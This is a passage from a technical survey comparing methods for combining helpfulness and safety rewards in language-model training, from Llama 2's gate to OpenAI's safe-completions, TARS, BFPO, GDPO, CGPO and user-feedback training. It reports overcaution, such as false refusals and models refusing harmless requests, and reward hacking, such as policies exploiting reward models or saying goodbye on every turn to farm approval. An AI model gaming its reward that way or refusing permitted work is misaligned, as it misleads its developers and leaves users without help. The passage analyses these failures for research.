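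The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good, while Meta's logit increases it. With a log-sigmoid and a reference score of zero, raising a safety score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04 to the reward, compared with 1.65 under Meta's logit. Raising the score from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.69 with the log-sigmoid. Training this way therefore rewards a policy much more for fixing its worst answers than for making safe answers even more cautious.

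Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using 220-million-parameter reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both aims. For the baseline, they used a weighted sum of the raw scores, tried nine weights and reported the best. The transformed sum had a higher win rate at every distance from the starting model. The gap was widest at large distances, where the baseline's results got worse as the trained model exploited its reward models.

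They also checked for two known shortcuts in runs that trained for either helpfulness or harmlessness alone. A policy trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to write lists, and one trained on raw harmlessness scores tended to tell users to see a therapist, lawyer or other professional. Both habits were much rarer with transformed scores. Referring users to professionals closely resembles the caution that Meta's gate could encourage on tagged prompts.

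The method still needs tuning, because the reference scores determine the balance between aims, as weights would. A low reference for one aim is easy to beat, so training soon concentrates on the other. When combining both aims, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and set that prompt's references at the median harmlessness score and the 75th percentile for helpfulness. They admit that these choices probably weren't optimal. In a helpfulness experiment, setting the reference to zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw scores. Applying the formula to Meta's reward models without references would repeat this mistake, at least with the helpfulness model, whose scores had no fixed zero.

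### Multiplying usefulness by safety

OpenAI used a plain product for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for safety-related prompts as

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline answer. The helpfulness score h can be high either because the answer does what the user asked or because it serves the user's underlying goals through safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

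The product of the two scores rewards the policy for making a helpful answer safer, whatever the answer's current safety score. Raising answer A's safety score from 0.21 to 0.95 would lift its reward from 0.206 to 0.931. Under Meta's gate, an untagged A would get 0.98 before and after. On a tagged prompt, making the refusal in B more useful would raise its reward under the product but not under the gate, which ignores helpfulness in that case.

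In the table of four answers, the product narrowly ranks A above B, which looks wrong for a scam. OpenAI's score definitions would probably reverse that order, because a definite violation would get a safety score of 0 and so no reward, while B's advice about honesty and financial help would count towards h. How the scores are defined may therefore matter as much as multiplying them. The log-sigmoid sum is also based on a product, since log R_s + log R_h = log(R_s·R_h). With the same scores, the two rules rank single answers identically, but the logarithm penalizes the lowest scores much more heavily.

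OpenAI's approach was partly a reaction to training based on the prompt. Its earlier model o3 had learned to comply or refuse depending on whether a request looked malicious. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. This objection also applies to Meta's tag, which changes the reward according to the prompt, but less strongly because the safety model still scores the answer.

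To test the new training, OpenAI built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. An automated grader scored both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful. For malicious prompts, the gain was more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety information 2.

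Human reviewers saw a similar pattern. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version's in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so these results don't merely show that the model had learned its grader's rules.

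| Comparison between production models | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that human reviewers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 32% | 56% |
| Moderate or high harm among unsafe answers on biological risks | 42.7% | 14.7% |

These differences are larger, but GPT-5 was also a more capable model with different training data. The controlled comparison is better evidence, but its baseline was a model trained to refuse or comply, not one trained with another way of combining two scores. OpenAI changed the supervised examples along with the reward, teaching the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for the combined changes, but they don't show how multiplying the scores compares with adding them, using a constraint or using Meta's gate.

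### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

The method closest to Meta's tag is TARS, which Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. It uses a safety score for prompts labelled harmful and a helpfulness score for prompts labelled harmless:

$$r = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ r_n & \text{for harmless prompts} \end{cases}$$

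The factor r_f is 1 if the model formats its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise. The safety score comes from OpenAI's moderation service, which rates an answer's harmfulness in several categories. The helpfulness score comes from a public reward model. TARS has no equivalent of Meta's 0.15 threshold, so an unsafe answer to a prompt labelled harmless keeps its full helpfulness score.

Its safety score does have a useful feature that Meta's lacks. The reward is 1 whenever the highest harm rating is below 0.1, so the policy gains nothing by becoming more cautious once it is under that threshold.

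Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 prompts, varying the share of harmful ones from 10% to 90%. More harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more. When all the prompts were harmful, the safety reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model refused even harmless requests. Using only a safety score on some prompts carries this risk, and the reward on the other prompts keeps the model useful.

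The choice of harmless prompts matters too. When the researchers mixed in requests that only look harmful and scored the answers for helpfulness, the model refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest and stayed about as resistant to attacks. Meta could have countered some of Llama 2-Chat's false refusals by including more untagged prompts with alarming words.

Kim and colleagues also tried scoring harmful prompts with the general preference model instead of a separate safety score. They plotted resistance to attacks against willingness to answer harmless prompts, and the curves for the two approaches were close together. Splitting the rewards let them reach a wider range of balances, including much safer ones, but didn't clearly give a better model at any particular balance. This result is the most relevant to Meta's tag, and suggests that the tag gives developers more control but that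 a good single reward can do about as well when they don't need an extreme balance. The experiment used one small reasoning model and prompts from datasets already labelled harmful or harmless, so it provides little evidence about the harm from mistaken tags.

### Putting both aims into the labels

Developers can also avoid combining scores during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, fold both aims into one supervised objective, BFPO. For each pair of answers, a label sets how far training should shift the odds towards the more helpful one:

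$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}I_{\text{safe}}(\text{more helpful}) - \tfrac{1}{2}I_{\text{safe}}(\text{less helpful}) - \alpha$$

The indicator I is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With the paper's setting of α = 0.5, the label is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful one is. A negative label favours the less helpful answer, even when both are unsafe, because more detailed harmful answers do more damage. If B and C count as safe and A and D as unsafe, these labels rank C first, then B, then the two unsafe answers.

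Mistral-7B fine-tuned with BFPO on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs scored 77.2 on a combined safety benchmark and 13.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness. Direct Preference Optimization on the same data scored 49.0 and 14.7. IPO, which has a similar squared loss but gives every preferred answer the same positive label, scored 74.1 and 13.2, so BFPO's varying labels added only about three points of safety over IPO. The gain was larger when an existing chat model was further trained on 1,500 red-teaming prompts, where BFPO scored 73.9 and IPO 66.1.

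Zhang and colleagues compare BFPO with Llama 2 and report similar safety with much less data. But the finished models also differ in their pretraining, annotations and training methods, so the result can't be attributed to how either one combines helpfulness and safety. Their reinforcement-learning baseline took both scores from a single public reward model, and they suspected its scores didn't separate answers well enough to train on.

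They also describe the combined rewards in Llama 2 and Safe RLHF as close to a bilinear function, which multiplies the two scores. This approximates Meta's gate poorly in the cases that matter most. For example, an untagged answer A gets 0.98 from the gate but 0.206 if the two scores are multiplied.

### Normalising each score separately

Recent work has paid more attention to the scale of the scores. When there are several rewards, GRPO usually adds them together and rescales the totals within each group of answers to a prompt. *GDPO* (2026) points out that this discards information. Suppose a group has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer beats the other on a single reward, the totals might be 1 and 0, which rescale to +1 and −1. If it beats the other on both, the totals are 2 and 0, which also rescale to +1 and −1, so the policy gets the same signal.

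GDPO rescales each reward within the group before adding. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, sets out the calculation. In simpler notation, an answer's rescaled score on reward k is

$$z_k = \frac{r_k - m_k}{s_k}$$

where r_k is the answer's original score, and m_k and s_k are the group's average and standard deviation on that reward. In the example, the better answer now gets +1 for winning on one reward and +2 for winning on both. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the signal from growing with the number of rewards.

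The same idea would address a weakness in Llama 2-Chat's training, which whitened the scores only after the gate had merged them. Rescaling scores within each prompt's group of answers would mostly solve this even without GDPO, because the gate uses the same reward model for every answer to a tagged prompt. Meta's PPO drew only one answer per prompt, so it had no such groups.

Putting helpfulness and safety on the same scale doesn't determine which should come first, though. GDPO's within-group step, applied to the four answers as one group, gives C 0.96, A −0.14, D −0.34 and B −0.49. This ranks the unsafe answer, D, above the refusal, B, whereas a plain sum ranked it below. Helpfulness varied slightly less than safety in this group, so rescaling increased helpfulness's influence. A developer who wants safety to take priority still has to add a weight, a limit or a gate.

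In published tool-calling results, GDPO improved both the format and the correctness of the calls more than GRPO did. Other researchers soon adopted it. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, with a vision model scoring the images on several criteria. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to a search agent but takes a weighted sum of the normalised rewards, which brings back the weights. These tasks are a limited guide to helpfulness and safety, because a tool call can be both well formatted and correct, while for some requests no answer can be both safe and exactly what the user asked for.

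## Which parts of the recipe did later developers keep?

Meta changed much of its own recipe within a year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta still collected preference data in rounds and still used rejection sampling for its next family of models, but dropped the margin term, replaced PPO and trained a single reward model.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" gives reasons for dropping the margin term and PPO, but none for going back to one reward model. Other developers explain even less. A part's absence from a later recipe is therefore weak evidence that it failed, since another change may have made it unnecessary.

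### Separate reward models

Llama 3's reward model covered all of the model's capabilities. It started from the pretrained checkpoint, whereas Llama 2's reward models started from the chat model. Meta's breakdown of Llama 3's human preference data lists general English (82%), coding, multilingual dialogue, and reasoning and tools, with no separate category for safety. However, Meta also had safety tuning datasets, which it improved with findings from red-teaming.

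Developers did keep a separate safety model outside training. Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, can screen users' prompts, the model's answers or both. Screening both in English cut safety violations by 86% but doubled false refusals, so there was still a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Developers can limit a filter to chosen categories of harm, whereas a safety reward changes the policy's weights and can't be switched off after training.

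Other researchers at Meta soon returned to training separate reward models. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) trained one for helpfulness, one for safety and one for engagement, which predicts whether a user will like an answer. They used a single helpfulness model for chat, instruction following, mathematics and code because these tasks are positively correlated, and they expected it to do better than a separate model for each. By this reasoning, developers need separate reward models only for aims that conflict.

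Their experiments come close to testing this. They trained a PPO baseline with one reward model fitted to all the preference data and compared it with three versions of their own method, which used the three reward models. They also ran DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which needs no reward model.

| Training method | Reward models | Safety violations | False refusals | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Zero-shot HumanEval (code) |
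|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 2% | 17% | 16.3% | 59% |
| PPO | One | 3% | 12% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| New method, policy gradient | Three | 5% | 4% | 25.9% | 76% |
| New method, rejection sampling | Three | 2% | 12% | 43.2% | 70% |
| New method, online DPO | Three | 1% | 24% | 18.1% | 57% |

The new method's advantage is clear on chat and code but not on safety. The policy-gradient version refused far fewer harmless prompts than PPO but had the most violations. The online DPO version had the fewest violations but refused the most harmless prompts. Only the rejection-sampling version improved on PPO without doing worse on either measure, and it gained only one point. The new method also added automatic judges and rescaled the rewards, so these differences don't isolate the effect of separate reward models.

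DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model, DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each candidate pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed. It trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

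Meta trained its safety model on pairs of answers and added an extra loss for the safe and unsafe labels. DeepSeek used only the labels, which give the scores a fixed reference point but don't directly show which of two safe answers is better. DeepSeek may have lost little by leaving out the pairs, since Llama 2's safety model ranked pairs of safe answers only slightly better than chance despite training on them.

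Developers of reasoning models also have a new reason to keep the two scores separate. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Its safety model also scored the reasoning, because harmful content can appear there. A single reward model scoring one text couldn't do both.

The simplest objection to Llama 2's two reward models is still the InternLM2 team's, that extra models require more computation. Later designs partly address this problem. *The Perfect Blend* used a safety model with 8 billion parameters and a helpfulness model with 70 billion. It also assigned each prompt to one task with one reward model, so no answer needed scores from all three reward models.

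### The margin term

Meta later removed the margin from Llama 2's reward model loss and kept the rest, explaining that it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". It published no figures for this, but the margin had added only about half a point of accuracy in Llama 2. More data could plausibly make the margin redundant. If annotators choose one kind of answer more consistently when the difference between answers is large, a reward model trained on enough pairs can learn the size of the difference from their choices alone.

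Meta still used the strength of preferences in Llama 3, however. Annotators graded each choice on a four-point scale, and Meta trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". Under Llama 2's large margins, those grades would have had margins of 3 and 2, and the discarded grades margins of 1 and 0, so the filtering had already removed most of the variation that the margin was meant to express.

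Meta now effectively counted all strong preferences equally and ignored weak ones, much as Anthropic had in 2022. DeepSeek also filtered out close pairs and does not describe using a margin.

Researchers have continued to work on margins. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets them from the reward model's confidence, without asking annotators for grades, and reports better accuracy and downstream task performance. In one test in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a margin of 1 left DPO's RewardBench score at about 71.5, while margins based on ground-truth preference strengths raised it to 73.7.

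### Repeated data collection

For Llama 3, Meta explicitly followed Llama 2's practice of collecting data in rounds. In each of six rounds, it gathered new preference annotations and supervised fine-tuning examples, using the latest models to generate answers. It made the prompts harder as the models improved and aimed them at areas where the models lagged.

Annotation became more elaborate. Meta deployed several models in each round, some specialised in skills such as code, and annotators compared answers from two different models. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen answer by editing it or giving the model feedback. The edited answer ranked first, followed by the chosen one and then the rejected one. Editing draws on annotators' writing without requiring them to produce a better answer from scratch, which was already difficult with Llama 2.

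Meta also began treating old data differently depending on its use. It trained the reward model on the suitable pairs from every round, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. DPO learns from stored pairs without sampling new answers, so pairs from an early, weaker model would train the policy to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. Recent pairs are closer to what the current policy would write. The reward model has to score a wide range of answers, which is a reason to keep the older pairs in its training data.

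DeepSeek, by contrast, describes training each of DeepSeek-R1's reward models on one fixed dataset, and describes no cycle of fresh human comparisons. It avoided learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic, where programs could check the answers. It said that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. Llama 2's developers had relied on such retraining to keep reward hacking in check. DeepSeek still used learned rewards for ordinary chat, where it had no automatic check.

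A product with many users can supply new feedback without hired annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also from Meta, describes a reward model trained on a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot, labelled by whether the user had added a heart emoji. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the researchers oversampled those responses until they made up a tenth of the data. This signal is cheap to collect but narrower than an annotator's judgement. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

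### Rejection sampling

All of these projects used some form of rejection sampling. Llama 3's developers reported that they usually sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, a number the Llama 2 paper had left out. Lambert's complaint that developers rarely document this method applies less to Llama 3 than to most models.

The answers came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, or from the one that was best at a particular skill. In later rounds, Meta added system prompts to steer the answers towards a suitable tone or format. It also stopped relying on the reward model alone to judge examples and had a Llama 3 checkpoint grade them too. The two methods often disagreed, and Meta kept any example that either one rated highly. This combination found more of the good examples in Meta's internal test, which suggests that a high reward was by then one sign of quality among others.

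Llama 2's version trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer even when every candidate was bad. Xu and colleagues addressed this weakness by first discarding answers that fail any of the automatic judges or have drifted too far from the starting policy. Their version then picks the best remaining answer and gives it more weight in fine-tuning if its reward is high. If no answers remain, it uses a stored baseline answer, or skips the prompt if that answer also fails.

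*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also used rejection sampling, with only four answers per prompt. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of four would score about one standard deviation above average, a weaker selection than Llama 3's. But the researchers updated the policy for around 10,000 steps and drew new answers from it throughout, which gave rejection sampling much of the depth that Llama 2's developers had wanted from PPO.

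DeepSeek used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. It sampled answers from the model produced by the first stage, fine-tuned on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and then began the second stage. Llama 2's final version was trained in a similar order.

### PPO

None of the later projects used PPO for its final model. For Llama 3, Meta tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta published no results from this comparison.

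Meta made two changes to DPO. It excluded formatting tokens from the loss because they appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected this was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. It also added a term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen answer, because DPO can otherwise lower the probability of both answers as long as the rejected one falls further.

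Two months later, *The Perfect Blend* instead found that PPO beat DPO on both chat benchmarks and had fewer false refusals. PPO also scored slightly higher, 81% against 79%, on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark that Meta had named as a strength of DPO. The two findings may be compatible, because DPO may match PPO only when it is regularly trained on new data. *The Perfect Blend* ran DPO on a fixed set of mostly public data, while Llama 3's DPO used new preference pairs from recent models in every round.

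The PPO model solved fewer than 1% of HumanEval problems without examples, but it could still program. With four worked examples in the prompt, it solved 66%, close to DPO's 70%. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from their own policy-gradient method, its zero-shot coding scores fell in the same way after 180 steps. The collapse therefore seems to come more from training on code with a learned reward and no check on correctness than from PPO itself. Separating the rewards didn't prevent it either, since the version without judges still had its three reward models.

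DeepSeek used GRPO, proposed as a simpler and less resource-intensive alternative to PPO, with groups of 16 answers to each question. It also loosened the clipping in its first stage, using a threshold of 10 where Llama 2 had used 0.2, because lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens. A threshold of 10 allows an elevenfold rise in a token's probability.

The second stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. At 512 answers per step, those 400 steps covered at most about 205,000 answers, the same as the longest of Llama 2's runs, which used an older algorithm, PPO.

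### The piecewise rule

Later projects kept the idea of sorting prompts from the safety gate, but not its threshold on the answer's safety score. None of them reports testing the gate and finding that it worked poorly.

The switch to DPO is enough to explain why Llama 3's training no longer used a gate to choose between helpfulness and safety scores. DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected answer, and whoever labels the pair has already settled any conflict between helpfulness and safety.

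Xu and colleagues criticised combining rewards in a weighted sum. They argued that a mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for ordinary requests but still produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They cited DeepMind's Sparrow, among others, as an example of this approach. The criticism doesn't apply to Llama 2's gate, which never mixes the scores.

Their own method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), is closer to the gate than to a weighted sum. It sorts prompts into tasks such as general chat and harmful intent, either when they are collected or by asking a language model to classify them. Each task has its own reward model and its own judges, which may be simple programs or language models. The reward in the policy-gradient version, before a further deduction for drifting from the starting policy, is

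$$R = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big) & \text{if the answer passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here ȳ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. Subtracting its score puts rewards from different prompts and reward models on a comparable scale, as the reference answers do in the log-sigmoid sum.

The judges also correct an imbalance in the gate, which had a rule for unsafe answers but none for false refusals. In general chat, CGPO gives a false refusal a reward of zero. It also trains on XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Both measures probably helped the policy-gradient version reach its low false refusal rate of 4%. However, the benchmark that measured this rate was partly modelled on XSTest, so the training prompts may have given that version an advantage.

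CGPO also has gaps. It applies the safety judge only to prompts classed as harmful, so the policy would receive no safety penalty for a racial slur in a bedtime story. Llama 2's threshold existed to catch such cases. On harmful prompts, CGPO gives no credit for helpfulness, so a curt refusal can be rewarded as much as a useful safe answer unless the safety model scores the latter higher. OpenAI's safe-completion training addresses this by multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores.

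*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* cites both Llama 2 and *The Perfect Blend* as models for optimising several rewards at once. Its researchers, many of whom had worked on CGPO, paired each reward model with its own set of prompts. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and varied the weight on predicted heart reactions. Then they tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts per model:

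| Weight on user approval | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, the policy learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so on every turn, even when the user had not finished. Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount at both weights. The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The researchers wrote that they had maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

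As a remedy, they suggested rewarding user approval only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high. That would bring back a threshold like the one in Llama 2's gate, but applied to the helpfulness score instead of the safety score.

DeepSeek has the simplest rule for choosing a reward model. Each general query belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and the matching reward model scores the answers. Like CGPO, it doesn't check the safety of answers to ordinary queries. But because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, DeepSeek avoided Llama 2's problem of whitening two sets of scores with different spreads together.

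Weighted sums of rewards are still used. *JudgePanel* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as judges, uses a form of GDPO as its base algorithm, which adds the normalised rewards with fixed weights.

The table sets the parts of Llama 2's recipe against the later projects, with RLUF standing for reinforcement learning from user feedback.

| Part of Llama 2's recipe | Llama 3 (2024) | CGPO (2024) | RLUF (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
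|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate helpfulness and safety reward models | One reward model | Kept, with a third for engagement | Kept, with a third for user approval | Kept |
| Margin term | Dropped; weak preferences filtered out | Standard loss | Standard loss | None described; close pairs filtered out |
| Repeated data collection | Kept, in six rounds | Fixed datasets | No rounds described | No rounds described |
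| Rejection sampling | Kept, with 10 to 30 answers | Kept in one version, with judges | Kept, with 4 answers | Kept, between two stages of reinforcement learning |
| PPO | DPO | Three new algorithms | Rejection sampling with frequent updates | GRPO |
| Piecewise rule | None described | Prompts sorted by task; judges replace the threshold | Prompts sorted by task; no threshold | Prompts sorted by dataset; no threshold |
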